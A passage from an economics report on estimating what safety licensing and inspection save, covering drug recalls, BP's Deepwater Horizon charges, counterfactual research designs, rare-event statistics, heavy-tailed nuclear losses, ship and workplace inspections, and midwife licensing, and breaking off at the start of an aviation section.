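Rivals often gain from a recall when no new rules are on the way. *The Competitive Effects of Drug Withdrawals* examines the 1997 withdrawal of two anti-obesity drugs used in the combination known as fen-phen, which could have fatal side effects. More patients stopped taking the remaining drugs of the same type, but overall use of those drugs still rose. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, a study of 1,460 US recalls of all kinds between 1990 and 2014, found that rivals' shareholders also gained in the short term. In these cases, the recalling firm's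 lost sales were therefore partly a transfer to rivals.

Share prices can also fall sharply when few people have been hurt. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002) reports that shareholders lost more when a company dropped a drug during advanced clinical trials than when it withdrew one already on sale. Patients usually suffer more from the drug already on sale, because many more of them have taken it. But investors respond to the loss of expected profits, and a drug that never reaches the market loses all of its expected sales.

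The obvious costs of a safety warning can leave much of a company's loss unexplained. In *Unpacking the Effects of Adverse Regulatory Events*, Higgins, Yan and Chatterjee found that makers of drugs whose labels had to change lost between $569 million and $882 million in market value on average. Lost sales of the drugs themselves explained $186 million. They attribute the remaining $383 million to $696 million to a decline in future innovation, but another study might have attributed such a remainder to lost reputation, because share prices can be used to measure its size but provide very little evidence of its cause.

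### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the sea for nearly three months. The disaster is useful here because BP published its costs from the spill year after year. It is not evidence that licensing prevents such accidents, since US regulators had approved the well.

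In its *Annual Financial Report* for 2010, BP recorded charges of $40.9 billion after the explosion and warned that the final amount was very uncertain. Its result for shareholders went from a profit of $16.6 billion in 2009 to a loss of $3.7 billion in 2010. The total charged fell by $3.7 billion in 2011, partly because of settlements with other companies. It rose by $5.0 billion in 2012, including $3.85 billion that BP agreed to pay to settle a federal criminal case. BP charged a further $11.7 billion in 2015, $6.6 billion in 2016 and $2.7 billion in 2017. By the end of 2017, the total was $65.8 billion before tax, 61% more than the figure for the first year.

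BP had not yet paid all of that money. According to *BP Upgraded as Oil Spill Finally Resolved* (Good, 2018), the company still had to pay $23 billion over the next 17 years. Adding this to the $65.8 billion would count it twice, because a company records a charge when it can estimate the cost, even if it pays much later. Adding the $3.2 billion after tax in BP's *fourth quarter 2018 results* would also be double counting, because that figure is for payments. If BP paid the $23 billion in equal yearly instalments, the payments would be worth $17.8 billion in 2018 at a discount rate of 3%, and $13.2 billion at 7%.

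The $65.8 billion is a private loss, and converting it to a social loss takes several corrections. The criminal settlement is a transfer, although any part spent on restoring the Gulf also pays for a real loss. Payments to local businesses are harder to classify. Fish that nobody could catch were a social loss, but a tourist who avoided the Gulf coast may have spent the same money at a hotel in another state. The money BP recovered from other companies has to be added back, because those companies bore that part of the loss. Tax deductions would likewise have moved part of BP's cost to taxpayers without reducing it.

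Valuing the eleven deaths at $10 million each adds $110 million, minus any compensation to the families already included in BP's total. That is under 0.2% of BP's charges. An estimate of what offshore safety rules save would therefore depend far more on the value assigned to the pollution than on the value assigned to lives, whereas in aviation the value assigned to lives usually matters most.

BP's total also leaves out some private losses. In a later *Annual Financial Report*, BP listed among the remaining uncertainties the damage to its reputation and the possible effect on its licence to operate. It also warned investors that a major accident could lower its credit rating and make borrowing more expensive. The fall in BP's share price in 2010 would have reflected these fears, but it also reflected the expected clean-up, fines and lawsuits, so adding it to the charges would count some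 losses twice.

BP generally buys insurance only when a law or contract requires it, so it bore much more of the cost itself than an airline does after a crash. It could do so because of its size. The $65.8 billion was about four times its 2009 profit, and a small drilling company with the same accident would not have had the assets to pay.

If BP's charges roughly match the social loss, a rule that cut the yearly chance of such a spill from 2% to 1% would save an expected $658 million a year. The same calculation in early 2011, using BP's first figure, would have given $409 million.

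## Working out what would have happened without the licence

The $658 million saving from the offshore rule depended on an assumption that the rule halved the chance of a spill. Replacing that assumption with an estimate requires working out how many spills would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe this directly, because an industry cannot be licensed and unlicensed at the same time. Researchers therefore use a substitute, such as the industry's own past, another country, or firms that the rule does not cover. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the substitute matches what would have happened without the rule.

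### Six research designs

The weakest design compares an industry before and after licensing begins. It works only if the accident rate would otherwise have stayed the same, and in most industries safety was already improving. If accidents had been falling by 5% a year, they would be 23% lower after five years even if the licence had no effect. A graph of accident rates before licensing would show such a decline. Researchers can project the earlier trend forward and compare the licensed years with it, but they must then assume that the trend would have continued.

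Benson (2022) faced this problem in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, which studies why American reactor licences became slower to obtain. A 1971 court ruling required the nuclear regulator to prepare its own environmental assessments. Construction permits issued before the ruling took 14 months on average, while those under review at the time took 40. But waiting times were already growing in the late 1960s, so Benson does not attribute the whole increase to the ruling.

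Before-and-after comparisons also mislead when a law follows a disaster, as safety laws often do. If an industry that averages four accidents a year gets a licensing law after a year with nine, a return to the usual four will look like a 56% improvement.

Comparing countries with and without a licence avoids both problems but introduces others. The countries must be alike in everything else that affects accident figures, including wealth, technology and how well they keep records. A gap in outcomes that the licence could not affect suggests they are not alike. If the country that licenses chemical plants also has fewer drownings, for example, its people may be more careful in general. Licences can also have effects abroad, since a country that does not certify aircraft itself still mostly buys models that American or European authorities have certified.

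Incomplete records are a serious problem for these comparisons. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 nuclear accidents worldwide, with their costs. From 1980 to 2014, North America had 7.4 recorded accidents per 1,000 reactor-years that cost more than $20 million, and Western Europe had 2.5. European reactors may have been about three times as safe, or the search may have missed more of the accidents in Europe because it used English keywords and newspapers.

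Difference-in-differences combines the two comparisons. Suppose one region starts licensing chemical plants and its neighbour does not. Accidents per 1,000 plants fall from 10 to 6 in the first region and from 8 to 7 in the second. Researchers take the neighbour's fall of 1 as the change that would have happened anyway and attribute the remaining 3 to the licence. The regions can differ in their level of safety, but their accident rates must have been on parallel paths, so the gap between them should not already have been narrowing before the licence. Researchers can test this by repeating the calculation as if the licence had begun a few years earlier. Any "effect" they find before the real start date must come from something else.

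Firms can bias the comparison by moving. If the owners of the most dangerous plants move across the border to escape the licence, accidents rise there and licensing looks more effective than it is. Comparing products that cannot easily substitute for one another is safer. Researchers can sometimes do this when a regulator moves one type of medical device into a different risk class.

Comparing plants just above and just below a licensing threshold can provide a closer match. If plants storing more than 100 tonnes of a chemical need a licence, those with 99 tonnes and those with 101 should be about equally dangerous, and a sudden drop in accidents at 100 tonnes is probably due to the licence. This fails if firms choose which side of the threshold to be on, and a cluster of plants at 99 tonnes would suggest that they do. It also fails if another rule starts at the same point. The threshold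 can also be a date, as in studies of drug review deadlines, but a rush of applications just before the date is a similar warning. Even a sound result applies only near the threshold, and the plants that could cause a disaster may store far more, perhaps 10,000 tonnes.

Structural models are harder to rank. The researcher models how firms and the authority make decisions, estimates the model's unknown quantities from real data, and then calculates what the firms would do without a licence. This is valuable where no unlicensed firms exist, but the model must remain accurate in conditions that nobody has observed. In his numerical example, Shavell assumed how much extra spending on care reduces accidents. A researcher estimating that effect in a licensed industry would see only firms that already meet the standard, and would have to extrapolate to spending below it. There is reason to doubt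 the model if it badly predicts data held back from the estimation, or if its answer changes greatly under another reasonable assumption.

Engineers use a related kind of model, called probabilistic safety analysis, which lists the ways a reactor could fail and gives each a probability and a cost. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared such an analysis with the record of actual losses. In the model, losses much above $1 billion were extremely unlikely, but the record showed no apparent upper limit. According to Wheatley and colleagues, some specialists reply that most of these analyses leave out whole classes of accident, such as those that start outside the plant. That defends the method, but the existing estimates are still unreliable as a counterfactual.

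Random assignment is the strongest design. If a lottery decides which firms need a licence, the two groups differ at the start only by chance. The lottery must include enough firms to even out those differences, firms must stay in their assigned groups, and unlicensed firms must not copy licensed ones. If more firms drop out of one group than the other, that is a sign the experiment has failed. No government will exempt airliners from licensing by lottery, but an authority can randomise part of its work, as some have done with workplace inspections. Such an experiment estimates the effect of an additional inspection, which may be far smaller than the effect of the whole licensing regime.

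### Riskier firms attract more scrutiny

Authorities tend to review the firms that worry them most more closely, which can make good oversight appear harmful. Suppose an authority gives risky plants a thorough review and the rest a quick one. The risky plants would each have had four incidents a year after a quick review, but the thorough review reduces this to three. The safer plants each have two. The thoroughly reviewed plants have 50% more incidents than the others, even though the thorough review prevented a quarter of the incidents they would otherwise have had.

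This may explain one of Benson's results. Applicants for reactor licences had to file safety reports, which they often amended because the regulator found them inadequate. Reactors with many amendments later had about as many incidents as reactors with few amendments. The data fit two explanations: the amendments may have been useless, or they may have brought poor designs up to the standard of good ones.

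Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing for other differences between firms. Benson allowed for factors such as a reactor's size and age and its builder's experience, and found that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews later reported fewer incidents. Construction flaws could still have affected both the length of the review and the number of incidents. If flawed reactors got longer reviews, the comparison would understate how much the reviews reduced incidents.

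A better solution is to find an instrument, something that changes how closely the authority looks at a firm but affects the firm's safety in no other way. Benson considered interest rates and growth in electricity demand, which both influenced how fast utilities pursued their licences, but a utility that delays its own project for lack of money doesn't get a stricter review as a result. Benson also tried a state's political leanings as an instrument for its opposition to a reactor, but the statistical connection was too weak. Benson found no suitable instrument and so does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

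### Closer oversight finds more incidents

The number of recorded incidents equals the number that happened multiplied by the share reported, and licensing can change both. If actual incidents fall from 100 a year to 80 after a licensing law, but the share reported rises from 40% to 75%, recorded incidents rise from 40 to 60. The record then shows a 50% increase when incidents actually fell by 20%, an error known as detection bias. Detection bias can also make licensing look more effective than it is, because a firm that fears losing its licence may hide incidents.

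American reactors are less exposed to this bias than most industries because the law requires operators to report and the regulator keeps inspectors at every plant, but the bias is still hard to rule out. Benson describes a Californian committee that monitors the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant but has no power to regulate it. The committee's public meetings could lead the operator to run the plant more safely, or just make it more willing to file reports.

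The median loss per accident can mislead for the same reason. Wheatley and colleagues found that the median loss in nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. The drop came soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They suggest that the industry both improved its safety and began reporting more of its smaller accidents. Reporting more small accidents lowers the median even if reactors are as dangerous as before.

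Researchers can guard against detection bias by counting outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths or destroyed aircraft, or by using records that the licence does not affect, such as hospital admissions. If recorded minor incidents double and deaths stay the same, better reporting is the likely explanation. But deaths and destroyed aircraft are rare, so there may be too few to compare.

### A universal licence leaves nobody to compare

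Where every firm needs a licence, researchers usually compare firms that were reviewed more thoroughly with firms that were reviewed less. This can miss most of the benefit. Suppose a basic review reduces a plant's yearly accident risk from 1% to 0.2%, and a review twice as long reduces it to 0.18%. Comparing the two reviews would show a 10% reduction in risk, even though the longer review reduces risk by 82% compared with no review. If the second half of the longer review achieved nothing, the comparison would show no effect, and a careless reader might conclude that the entire review was useless.

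Rules that apply to every plant at once are harder still to evaluate. In the early 1970s, the American regulator adopted new criteria for the systems that cool a reactor's core in an emergency, and applied them to both existing and new reactors. Benson suspects that the largest improvements in reactor design came from such general rules. Comparing reactors from the same period could not detect those improvements, because the rules applied to every reactor.

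The remaining options are the period before the licence existed, a country without one, a similar activity that needs no approval, or a structural model. Similar answers from several of these are more convincing than an answer from one alone, provided that the methods do not share a flaw. For example, a century of falling road deaths and a model that assumes steady technical progress may both lead researchers to credit technology with a reduction that was caused by a rule they did not examine.

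### What a spotless record can prove

All these designs depend on counting accidents, but the most feared accidents hardly ever happen. If there are none in n unit-years, the statistical rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the yearly accident rate per unit, at 95% confidence. A unit-year is one plant, aircraft or other unit operating for one year.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If the chance of an accident in each unit-year is p, the chance of n unit-years without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate reasonably compatible with an accident-free record is the value of p that would produce such a record only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is above about 30, this value is close to 3/n.

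For 200 plants that have each operated for ten years without an accident, n is 2,000 unit-years and the upper limit on the accident rate is 0.15% a year. If an accident would cost $10 billion, this record is compatible with an expected loss of up to $15 million per plant each year, or $3 billion for all 200. Showing that the rate was no higher than 0.1% a year would take 3,000 accident-free unit-years.

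Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true rate could have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%. They also warn that a higher limit does not mean a higher risk. Suppose licensed plants have run for 2,000 unit-years and unlicensed plants for 500, all without an accident. The limits are 0.15% and 0.6%. They differ only because the licensed plants have a longer record, so they are not evidence that licensing cuts the risk by three-quarters.

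The limit is therefore a poor basis for calculating what licensing saves. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare options can produce inconsistent assessments, because a decision-maker may combine a pessimistic limit for one option with an ordinary estimate for another. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends starting from what people already know about the risk and updating it with the new record. If experience with similar plants counts as about one accident in 1,000 unit-years, another 2,000 without an accident lowers the estimate to roughly one in 3,000, or 0.03%. The result depends on how similar the earlier plants were, but readers can challenge that judgement.

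### How many accidents a comparison needs

Researchers can calculate how many accidents they would need to observe to detect an effect of licensing. Suppose licensed and unlicensed plants operate for the same number of unit-years. If licensing has no effect, each accident is equally likely to occur in either group. If licensing halves the accident rate, each accident has a one-in-three chance of occurring at a licensed plant. Researchers can therefore compare the two rates by testing a single proportion, the share of accidents at licensed plants. Gu, Ng and colleagues describe this method in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*.

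Two choices determine how much data the test needs. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power means having an 80% chance of detecting a halving if it is real. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, gives the formula:

N = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here N is the total number of accidents, p₀ is 1/2 and p₁ is 1/3. The top of the fraction is 1.377 and the bottom is 0.167, and squaring the result gives an N of about 68. If unlicensed plants have one accident per 1,000 unit-years, each group needs about 45,000 unit-years. The researchers would expect about 45 accidents at the unlicensed plants and 23 at the licensed ones.

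| Cut in the accident rate | Accidents needed in all | Unit-years per group if the unlicensed rate is 1 in 1,000 | Unit-years per group if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 350,000 | 3.5 million |
| 50% | 68 | 45,000 | 450,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

The world had 388 operating reactors in 2014. If half of them had been unlicensed, with one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, it would have taken about 230 years to collect enough data to detect an accident rate half as high among the licensed reactors.

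Even these figures are slightly optimistic. Peña (2012) points out in *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* that the approximation behind the formula does not always deliver the intended power. A correction in the NIST handbook raises the number of accidents needed from 68 to 74. The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent and that the two groups are otherwise alike. If the groups differ in other ways, a study with 680 accidents would give a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but it still would not isolate the effect of the licence.

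A study that is too small will often find no significant effect even when licensing works. If licensing halved an accident rate of one per 1,000 unit-years, researchers observing 2,000 unit-years in each group would expect two accidents at the unlicensed plants and one at the licensed plants. They could learn little from that difference, and its lack of statistical significance would not be evidence that licensing had failed.

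### When a few disasters dominate the losses

Estimating the average cost of an accident can be even harder than estimating how often accidents happen. In the list by Wheatley and colleagues, the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost $166 billion, close to 60% of the total for all 174 accidents. Including it raises the average loss from about $0.6 billion to about $1.6 billion. A researcher who calculated the average in 2010 could not have known from the data how much was missing.

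Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that, since 1980, an accident costing more than $20 million has had a chance of about (20/x)^0.55 of costing more than x million dollars. On this estimate, losses ten times as large are only about 3.5 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds more to the average loss than the step below it. The average is infinite unless something limits the largest possible loss.

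Real losses do have a limit, because there is only so much to destroy, but nobody knows where it is. Wheatley and colleagues calculated the average for three possible limits:

| Largest possible loss | Average loss per accident | Yearly saving from halving the number of accidents |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of Fukushima | $1.5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 10 times Fukushima | $5.4 billion | $2.7 billion |
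| 100 times Fukushima | $20.5 billion | $10.2 billion |

The savings in the last column assume one accident a year worldwide, which is about the estimated rate. The value of the same safety improvement varies thirteenfold with the assumed limit, which the data cannot settle, so an estimate should give results for several limits. The chance of another disaster is also uncertain. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of a loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years. In a later analysis of 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette changed this to 50% every 60 to 150 years.

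Using the median, or leaving out the largest loss, gives a steadier number but omits the harm that licensing is most supposed to prevent. The median nuclear loss fell after 1980, but the distribution's tail became heavier, and Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened after that date. Wheatley and colleagues ask whether better safety management suppressed moderate accidents but made extreme ones larger. This can't be determined from their data, partly because fuller reporting would also have lowered the median by adding small accidents. But a licence that prevented every accident except the worst could have an excellent record for decades and still reduce losses much less than the number of accidents prevented would suggest.

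### What precursor events can replace

Because disasters are rare, researchers often study precursor events, minor failures that could have led to a major one. For example, a reactor might lose its outside power supply and rely on diesel generators to keep the core cool. If the generators work, nothing serious happens. Analysts then use a model of the plant to estimate how likely the generators and other safeguards were to fail, and so how likely the event was to damage the core.

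Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident rate. Suppose a group of reactors has 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 20 × 0.001, or 0.02, which is one per 50,000 reactor-years. Estimating such a low rate from accidents alone would require a far longer record.

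The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme of this kind since 1979. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) reports that analysts found nine precursors in 165 incident reports from 2024 and a tenth through an inspection. Most had to raise the chance of core damage by at least one in a million to count as precursors. The programme identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, more than the 68 events needed to detect a halving. Precursors can therefore provide enough events to analyse, but they cannot provide a group of unlicensed reactors for comparison.

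Using precursors does not fully solve the problem of heavy tails either. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A licence could therefore halve the number of precursors and leave most of the risk in place. Researchers should weight each event by its probability of leading to an accident, although the weighted total then depends on a few events again.

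That probability comes from a model, because nobody observed the rest of the chain. If the model leaves out a way that a reactor can fail, the count will omit precursors to that failure. Precursors also provide little information about how large the losses from a disaster would be, or about safeguards that act late in the chain, such as the building that contains radiation after the core melts. A stronger building could prevent most of the harm from an accident without changing the number of precursors.

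Changes in the method of estimating risk can look like changes in safety. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that the estimated rate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1969–1979 to 0.16 in 1980–1981. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems and additional protection. But the programme later revised its criteria for choosing events several times and replaced a few generic models with models of individual plants. Sattison concludes that nobody should infer overall risk trends from its reports.

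Hunter covers a more recent decade, finds no significant overall trend in precursors, and takes the lack of an increase as a sign that licensing and oversight remain effective. But every reactor was licensed throughout that decade, so this result, like the airlines' safety record, cannot show what licensing achieved.

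## Sectors with many accidents: ships, workplaces and childbirth

Shipping accidents and workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure the effect of oversight within a few years or decades, as were deaths in childbirth a century ago. Most of this research examines inspections of firms that must already follow the rules. The best evidence on licensing itself comes from studies of American midwives.

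### Ship inspections

The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, is responsible for ensuring that the ship meets international safety rules. Private classification societies check the ship's design and condition. Some flag states enforce the rules weakly, so port authorities also inspect visiting foreign ships and can detain dangerous ones.

Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, estimated how much these port inspections save. They used data on more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 and on inspections by the American and Australian authorities and three industry schemes. They modelled how long ships survive before a total loss and how much an inspection improves a ship's chance of surviving. They then multiplied this improvement by the ship's insured values, which cover hull and machinery,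 cargo, and liability for pollution and other damage.

An accident rarely destroys everything that the insurance covers, so the method gives an upper and a lower figure. Suppose an inspection raises a ship's chance of surviving from 99.8% to 99.9%:

| Item | Insured value | Share lost in a typical sinking | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and machinery | $20 million | 100% | $20 million |
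| Cargo | $10 million | 80% | $8 million |
| Liability for pollution and other damage | $70 million | 20% | $14 million |
| Total | $100 million | | $42 million |

The inspection lowers the risk of loss by 0.1 percentage points, which saves an average of $100,000 if a sinking costs the full insured value, or $42,000 if it costs the more realistic adjusted value.

Knapp and colleagues found that a port inspection saved about $70,000 to $190,000 on average, but the median was $20,000 to $45,000, because a few inspections save far more than the rest. Savings are uneven because the calculation multiplies the fall in risk by the money at stake, and both vary enormously. *Econometric analysis of ship life cycles* (2008) puts the share of substandard ships at only 5–10%, and these are more likely to have expensive accidents. Savings were also higher for older and larger ships.

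The mean is the right figure for the total saving, because 1,000 inspections that save $117,000 on average save $117 million. The low median suggests that ports could skip many inspections and lose little of that saving, if they knew which ones to skip.

Ports did not choose ships for inspection at random. If inspectors picked ships that looked dangerous in ways the data do not record, the estimated savings are too low. The industry inspections appeared to save even more, especially for tankers, but an owner who submits to a customer's inspection may be more careful anyway.

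Knapp extended the method to the whole world fleet in *Quantification and Analysis of Risk Exposure in the Maritime Industry* (2021). The later estimate includes serious accidents that fall short of a total loss, and compares the savings with each ship's value at risk:

Value at risk = yearly chance of an accident × the sum, over all types of damage, of (chance of that damage in an accident × its insurable value)

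For the world fleet, the value at risk was $13.7 billion a year for serious accidents and $17.8 billion for all accidents. As a check, the figure for serious accidents, excluding cargo, was 12% higher than the insurance premiums for the same risks. Knapp estimated that inspections averted $3.9 billion a year in losses from serious accidents, or 25% of the value at risk, and $7.2 billion from all accidents, or 40%. The estimate for serious accidents is more reliable because many minor accidents go unreported. With about 80,000 inspections a year, the average saving is between $49,000 and $89,000 per inspection.

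Savings of 25% to 40% of the value at risk mean that inspections cut losses by about 20% to 29%. The value at risk is based on accidents that happened while ports were inspecting ships, so without the savings, losses would have been roughly 125% to 140% of that value.

The timing of the effect raises a further doubt. In Knapp's model, an inspection one to two months earlier made no detectable difference to the odds of a serious accident, but an inspection nine to twelve months earlier was associated with 21% lower odds. Repairs prompted by an inspection should help most when they are recent. If inspectors return sooner to ships they consider risky, a ship that has gone ten months without an inspection may already have been safe, and its safety would appear in the model as an effect of the old inspection.

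The pandemic also showed how much the savings depend on the model. The share of ships inspected fell from 21.3% in 2019 to 17.3% in 2020, excluding one large group of mostly European ports that had stopped sharing its data. The model's savings on serious accidents fell by 6%, but the actual rate of serious accidents also fell, from 1.68% to 1.29%. Knapp attributes this to the economic slump driving some substandard ships out of the market. That is plausible, but the 6% is then a calculation, and nobody observed the extra accidents.

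Inspecting the same ship more often may not make it safer. *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) used data on 183,000 port inspections and 11,700 accidents and found that some ships were over-inspected. The extra inspections did not necessarily lower the chance of an accident and could be associated with a higher one. Inspectors check dangerous ships more often, so this is weak evidence that inspections cause accidents, but it suggests that inspectors could use their time better. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) likewise found considerable room for safety gains if ports gave more weight to accident risk when choosing which ships to inspect.

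### Random inspections of workplaces

Workplace inspections provide stronger evidence because governments have assigned some of them by lottery. California's safety agency did so in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency had picked with 409 similar ones it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The data were also compatible with falls as small as 2% in injuries and 8% in cost. The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

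The researchers avoided detection bias by counting injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of firms' injury logs, which often become more complete after an inspection. But the comparison was not fully random, because they did not know the exact pool from which the agency had drawn its firms and so chose the comparison group by industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate" in a review.

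Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, estimated the monetary value of this result. The firms' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% cut saves $6,566 a year, or about $33,000 over the five years that the effect seemed to last. Levine added $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production and training replacements, for every dollar of compensation. This raised the saving for employers and their insurers to between $98,000 and $197,000 per inspection. In a separate calculation that included workers' lost wages, the saving to society was about $230,000.

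At least two-thirds of the employers' saving depends on the ratio of indirect to direct costs, which came from an insurer's survey of business executives. The saving also depends on the 26% fall in costs. If costs had fallen by only 9.4%, in line with the number of injuries, employers would have saved about $36,000 to $71,000. Neither estimate includes the value of avoiding pain and suffering, which would increase the saving.

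A larger study of federal inspections found a less certain effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) kept lists of workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. But in the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces chosen for inspection, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. At the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, they fell by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed statistical significance.

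Part of the gap exists because the lottery did not fully determine who was inspected. Inspectors visited about 80% of the chosen workplaces within four years, but also 24% of the others. Dividing the 3% by the difference of 56 percentage points gives an effect of about 5%, still well below 9%. The smaller estimates deserve more weight than the 9% usually gets, because they come from an analysis planned in advance, which leaves researchers less freedom to pick the most striking result.

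Even the small effect may justify the inspections. Each one cost OSHA about $3,400, so at 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the agency spent about $4,250 to prevent an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That figure excludes what firms spent fixing the problems.

The choice of which workplaces to inspect mattered about as much as the choice of which ships to inspect seems to. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose where to send inspectors. The extra benefit would have been worth up to $850 million over a decade. Past injury records are an imperfect guide to where to inspect, because a workplace with a bad record may have improved since, or an inspection may not make it safer.

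Neither study measured how the threat of inspection affects uninspected firms. OSHA and its state partners inspect under 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, so any deterrent effect on the rest could easily outweigh the effect on those inspected. The inspected and uninspected firms also had to obey the same rules, so the comparison doesn't measure what the rules achieve without an inspection.

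### Licensing midwives and electricians

Early American midwifery laws come closest to a test of licensing against no licensing. Midwives attended about half of US births in 1900, and most states let anyone do the work. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require a licence. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared changes in maternal deaths in these states with changes elsewhere, and found that licensing cut deaths by 7–8%. About 700 mothers died per 100,000 live births at the time, so this meant roughly 50 fewer deaths per 100,000.

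Most women gave birth at home with a single doctor or midwife, so the outcome was easier to connect with the licence than it would be in a modern hospital. The main alternative explanation is that hygiene was improving anyway in the states that passed these laws. Better general hygiene should also have reduced deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth. Anderson and colleagues checked those deaths, and the results suggested that general hygiene was not the cause. They also allowed for each state's existing trend, and used deaths from typhoid and some forms of tuberculosis to allow for water and milk quality.

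The size of the effect is still a little surprising. By 1935 midwives attended only 11–13% of births. If those births were about as dangerous as the rest, safer midwives alone could have cut total maternal deaths by 7–8% only by preventing more than half of the deaths among their patients. The estimate is easier to believe for the earlier years, when preventing about 15% of those deaths would have been enough.

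The licences also differed greatly. California required midwives to graduate from a recognised school and pass an exam, while Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence. The 7–8% is an average over all these laws, so it does not show how demanding a licence has to be.

Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20–30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. These licences widened women's choice of provider, whereas the early midwifery laws restricted a market that had been open to anyone. Childbirth had also become far safer since those laws, so there was less harm to prevent.

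Licensing seems to have done little for the safety of American electricians. A comparison between states found that it had no statistically significant effect on electricians' deaths or on how long injured electricians stayed off work. States with more licensing requirements had more reported injuries, possibly because licensing led to better reporting. Nationally, electricians' yearly injury rate fell from 6.5 to 2.4 per 100 workers between 1992 and 2007, as the number of states with a statewide licence rose from 38 to 45. But new federal safety standards in the mid-1990s are one likely reason for that decline.

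This is weak evidence that licensing electricians is useless. Four of the seven states that introduced a statewide licence already had local ones, and one of the other three introduced its licence only in 2007, the last year of the data. Deaths were also rare, at about two a year per 10,000 electricians, so the comparison could have missed a worthwhile effect. The comparison included only harm to electricians, but much of the case for licensing them is that bad wiring can electrocute customers or burn down their homes.

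### From frequent accidents to rare disasters

Together, the workplace and midwifery studies make it hard to argue that safety oversight never works, but their percentages may not hold in an industry where most of the expected loss comes from disasters. Suppose a chemical plant has small accidents that cost $1 million a year, and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss from the explosion is $10 million a year, ten times the loss from small accidents. An experiment might show that inspections cut small accidents by 9%, saving $90,000 a year. If inspections also cut the risk of an explosion by 9%, they would save another $900,000 a year in expected losses, but the experiment could not show whether they did.

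The effect on disasters could be smaller. Inspectors who see thousands of injuries learn which hazards cause them, but they cannot learn the causes of disasters this way if they have never seen one in their industry. Machine guards and tidy floors prevent many injuries but would not stop a runaway chemical reaction.

It could also be larger. Firms already have a financial reason to prevent common injuries, because they pay for many of them through insurance premiums and lost production. A judgement-proof firm has much less reason to prevent a disaster, so it leaves more precautions for a licensing authority to require. In the example, cutting the risk of an explosion by 1% would save $100,000 a year, more than the measured saving from small accidents. Inspections could therefore be worth having even if they have no detectable effect on injuries.

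The ship studies include sinkings and oil spills, but Knapp's later estimate uses the liability limits in international treaties to value pollution and deaths. A spill that did ten times as much damage as the limit would count only up to the limit, so the estimate leaves out part of the harm from the accidents that matter most in a heavy-tailed industry.

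## Aviation

Because there are no unlicensed airlines to compare with licensed ones, researchers have studied long-term trends, differences between countries, and small private aircraft, some of which face lighter rules. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes also led to a detailed record of how one approval went wrong.

### Five approvals before a flight

An airliner cannot carry passengers until the authorities have approved its design, its factory, the individual aircraft, the airline and the pilots.

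| Approval | Holder | What the authority has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Manufacturer | The design meets the safety standards |
| Production certificate | Manufacturer | The factory can build every aircraft to that design |
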